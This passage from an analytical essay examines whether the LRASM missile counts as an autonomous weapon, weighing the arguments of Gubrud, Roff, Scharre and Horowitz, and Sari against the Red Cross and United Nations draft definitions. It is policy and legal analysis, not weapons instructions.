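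Gubrud accepts that many existing weapons are autonomous and proposes to exempt some of them by name. A treaty could leave out landmines and missiles that fly to fixed coordinates, since other treaties address them. It could allow automatic defences against incoming missiles if people supervise them and their range is limited. It would ban LRASM and similar weapons outright or, failing that, limit their numbers and capabilities.

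Such a treaty could ban a missile that can tell ships apart while allowing the older Harpoon, which mostly can't. That might not lead to more wrong hits, because a Harpoon crew has to fire from closer range and with a more recent report, which leaves fewer ships that the missile could mistake for its target. But Gubrud mainly wants to prevent an arms race, not to make the next attack more accurate, and he worries more about the weapons that will follow LRASM than about LRASM itself. This is a coherent reason for a ban, but it requires evidence about where the technology is heading, beyond showing that LRASM makes a lethal decision.

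For weapons that leave some decisions to people, Gubrud suggests that an accountable person should have to act whenever the weapon interprets sensor data as showing the chosen target. The weapon would keep an encrypted record of the decision for inspectors to check later. LRASM could follow this rule only with a working datalink, so an enemy could stop the attack by jamming the link.

### "A distinction without a difference"

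Gubrud borrowed the phrase "a distinction without a difference" from Heather Roff, a researcher who studies autonomous weapons. She used it in the title of a 2015 post on the international politics blog Duck of Minerva, *Autonomous or "Semi" Autonomous Weapons?* The Pentagon calls a weapon semi-autonomous if a human operator has selected its targets. Roff points out that people always select something in advance, whether it is one ship, a type of radar, an infrared image of a tank or the examples from which software learns. If all of these count as selecting a target, a military can call any weapon semi-autonomous. She also complains that the 2012 directive does not define "operator", which could mean the programmer, the person who pushes the button or the commander who gives the order.

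The 2023 directive partly answers her point by defining an operator as a person who operates a weapon or the platform that carries it, which describes an aircrew much better than a programmer. The distinction can also affect how the missile is classified, because an LRASM sent to attack any enemy warship in an area would be autonomous even though people had written its target library.

Roff's objection is harder to answer if the crew names one ship but the missile carries only a library entry describing that ship's class. The people who wrote the entry may then have as much influence as the crew over which ship the missile accepts.

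The experts' own labels also support her. Roff lists Harpy among the weapons that people consider semi-autonomous, while Scharre and Horowitz call it autonomous.

An earlier Duck of Minerva post, apparently from November 2014, describes a conversation about LRASM. One colleague called the missile autonomous because it selects and engages a target, and another disagreed because a person selects the targets before launch. The author thought both were correct and that the real question was how much control people have, and at what stage. One suggestion in the post is to first define meaningless control, such as launching a weapon without considering the targets, the likely consequences or the civilians nearby. Any normal LRASM launch would involve more control than that, but so would many Harpy launches. A more useful question in the post is whether the missile may attack only ships that people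 have identified beforehand, or also other targets it finds in the search area.

Part of the confusion comes from the word "select". Roff told the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, that the Pentagon's definition does not make clear whether the word means "detect". *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) addresses this by describing how NATO forces choose targets. Officers find possible targets, gather information about them, check that an attack would be lawful and rank the ones they approve. Before attacking, operators must still confirm that the object is the approved target, a step Sari treats as part of target selection.

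In an LRASM attack on a named ship, people can do everything up to launch, but if the link is down at the end, the missile has to confirm the ship's identity. Sari concludes that target selection is not fully automatic even in a truly autonomous weapon, because people have already decided what kind of target it should look for. He would classify weapons by how they divide the work between people and machines. This describes LRASM better than saying that either the crew or the missile selects the target, but someone would still have to decide how much of the work the missile can do before it counts as autonomous.

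### Better recognition and older cues

Scharre and Horowitz would say that better recognition improves human control, because the missile would hit the chosen ship more often. Gubrud would say that the missile was making more important judgements without human supervision.

In the earlier example with 55 other ships, the missile hit its target in about 73 per cent of attacks and a wrong ship in 24 per cent. Suppose better software raises the chance of recognising the target from 95 to 99 per cent and cuts the chance of mistaking any one of the other ships for it from 1 to 0.1 per cent. The missile would then hit its target in about 96 per cent of attacks and a wrong ship in about 3 per cent. The crew's choice would determine the result much more often, so it would be odd to say that the crew had lost control.

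But the Navy could also accept the same risk as before and use the better software to fire on much older cues or into much busier waters. With these error rates, the chance of hitting the wrong ship returns to 24 per cent only when the search area contains about 570 other ships. The missile might then have to examine about ten times as many ships, and the crew would know less about what was around the target.

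Both sides have a point. Better recognition helps the missile hit the ship the crew chose more often if the Navy keeps firing on equally fresh cues. But if the Navy accepts older cues, better recognition may only let the crew leave more for the missile to work out. The second outcome is realistic because the Navy wanted LRASM to work with less precise cues.

A weightier judgement isn't necessarily a worse one, though. Work cites an analysis of combat in Afghanistan in which misidentified targets accounted for about half of the civilian casualties American forces caused. People made most of those mistakes. This is a good reason to compare the missile with real crews rather than perfect ones, but doing so requires error rates for LRASM in similar conditions.

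### Three possible hits

Suppose a crew orders an attack on one particular destroyer. The information on its location is an hour old, and the enemy has jammed the datalink. The missile might hit the destroyer, hit a similar ship while the destroyer is still in the area, or hit a similar ship after the destroyer has left.

If the missile hits the right destroyer, Scharre and Horowitz can say that the crew selected the target and the missile carried out the order. Gubrud would still call the missile autonomous, since nobody confirmed that the ship it found was the intended one. The hit alone does not settle the argument, because a missile that attacked the first large ship it found would sometimes hit the right one too, and the crew's choice would have had little to do with it. The crew can be credited with the hit only if the missile would have passed other ships to reach this one.

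If the missile hits a similar ship while the destroyer is still nearby, Scharre and Horowitz can treat the hit as an error. On their account, nobody selected the ship that the missile hit. Nobody selects a bystander hit by a stray bullet either, but the bullet doesn't identify anyone, whereas the missile wrongly identifies the ship as its target. The missile is more like a soldier who is ordered to shoot one man and shoots another who resembles him. The commander selected the intended victim, but the soldier mistook someone else for him. This case supports Gubrud's claim that the missile makes a judgement of its own. It does not prove that the missile is autonomous, because a person carrying out an order can make the same mistake.

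The hardest case for Scharre and Horowitz is one in which the chosen destroyer has left and the missile hits a sister ship. This can happen without any malfunction. If the missile carries a description of the class, the sister ship matches it, and the software does exactly what it would have done if it had found the chosen destroyer. The only difference is in the ships' movements, which are unknown to the crew and absent from the missile's data. Scharre and Horowitz could still call the weapon semi-autonomous because the Navy intended it to hit the chosen destroyer, but that defence is much weaker if the Navy knew that any ship of the class would count as a match.

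Better recognition of ship classes would not prevent this hit. The missile would have to tell one sister ship from another, receive a late update, or search only where the destroyer could still be. If it did one of these and ended the attack when it couldn't find the destroyer, Scharre and Horowitz would have a strong case that the crew had selected the target. Gubrud's position is more consistent, since he calls the missile autonomous in all three cases. But his definition therefore can't distinguish a missile that ends its attack when its target has gone from one that attacks the nearest substitute.

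Tan describes a similar problem on land. A brigade sends a swarm of drones after a particular formation of tanks that a patrol aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. Tan thinks it is unclear whether the drones should then be allowed to hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, because doing so would arguably break the connection with the commander's original judgement. An LRASM crew would face the same uncertainty if it ordered an attack on a flotilla that had dispersed by the time the missile arrived.

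The difference between the cases also matters in law. People who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a lawful military objective. Sari explains that a person who has chosen a specific target has to verify it before launching the weapon. If the weapon must find a member of a category, he argues, the duty applies to the object it finds, so nobody can complete the verification before launch. The attack on the missing destroyer starts with a specific target but ends with the missile finding a member of a category. The crew verified the destroyer, but nobody verified the ship that the missile hit. The attack may still have been lawful if that ship was an enemy warship, but if it was a neutral navy's frigate of the same design, the crew would have sunk it without anyone checking whose it was.

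### The Red Cross definition and the United Nations draft

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, defines autonomous weapons in a way that supports Gubrud's view. Scharre and Horowitz wrote in February 2015 that this definition essentially matched their own idea of an autonomous weapon. But according to Sari, the Red Cross's definition of that year explained "select" as to search for or detect, identify and track a target. LRASM does all of this and then attacks, so it is autonomous on that wording even if a crew designated the target ship.

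Under such a broad definition, many older homing missiles would also be autonomous, which Scharre and Horowitz wanted to avoid. The definition does less harm if governments use it to decide which weapons to scrutinize rather than which to ban. The Red Cross's 2026 definition covers weapons that "select and engage" one or more targets without human intervention. As Sari quotes it, the wording does not settle whether a choice made before launch counts as intervention. Sari also reports that the Red Cross expects operators to complete the legal verification before they activate a weapon. An LRASM crew with an old cue would then need to be confident that every ship the missile might accept was a lawful target.

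The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons have moved closer to the American position. In a draft from November 2024, the chair described systems that can "identify and/or select, and engage" a target without human intervention. Read literally, this would include LRASM, because the missile identifies a ship and attacks it, even if the crew selected it. The draft of 5 June 2026 covers only systems that identify, select and engage a target, all without intervention by the operator. The chair also excluded weapons whose users determine "the specific target or group of targets" to be attacked.

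The exclusion would probably decide LRASM's status. An order to attack one named destroyer, or any ship in a known flotilla, would keep the missile outside the definition. In March 2026 the draft referred only to users who choose "the specific target(s)", which made the flotilla order harder to classify. Under the June wording, it is less clear whether an order to attack any enemy warship in an area would also keep the missile outside the definition. A government could argue that all the warships in the area form a group, and the passage Sari quotes has no equivalent of the Pentagon's rule that a general class does not count.

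Sari justifies the exclusion with the example of a single target that people have already chosen and located. He writes that the weapon then has nothing left to select, even if it uses sensors to improve its aim. An LRASM crew, however, may know which ship it wants to hit without knowing where the ship is. Sari also notes that a homing missile becomes more like an autonomous weapon if its user lets it accept any target of a given class within a search area. An LRASM that carries a class description and an old cue may accept any ship of that class, even if its crew has one ship in mind.

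The June text is a nonbinding draft. If governments adopted it unchanged, LRASM would remain outside the definition as long as its crews named a ship or a group before launch. Governments could still disagree about the attack on the missing destroyer's sister ship. The United States could say that the crew had determined the target, and another government could reply that the crew had determined a different ship from the one the missile sank.
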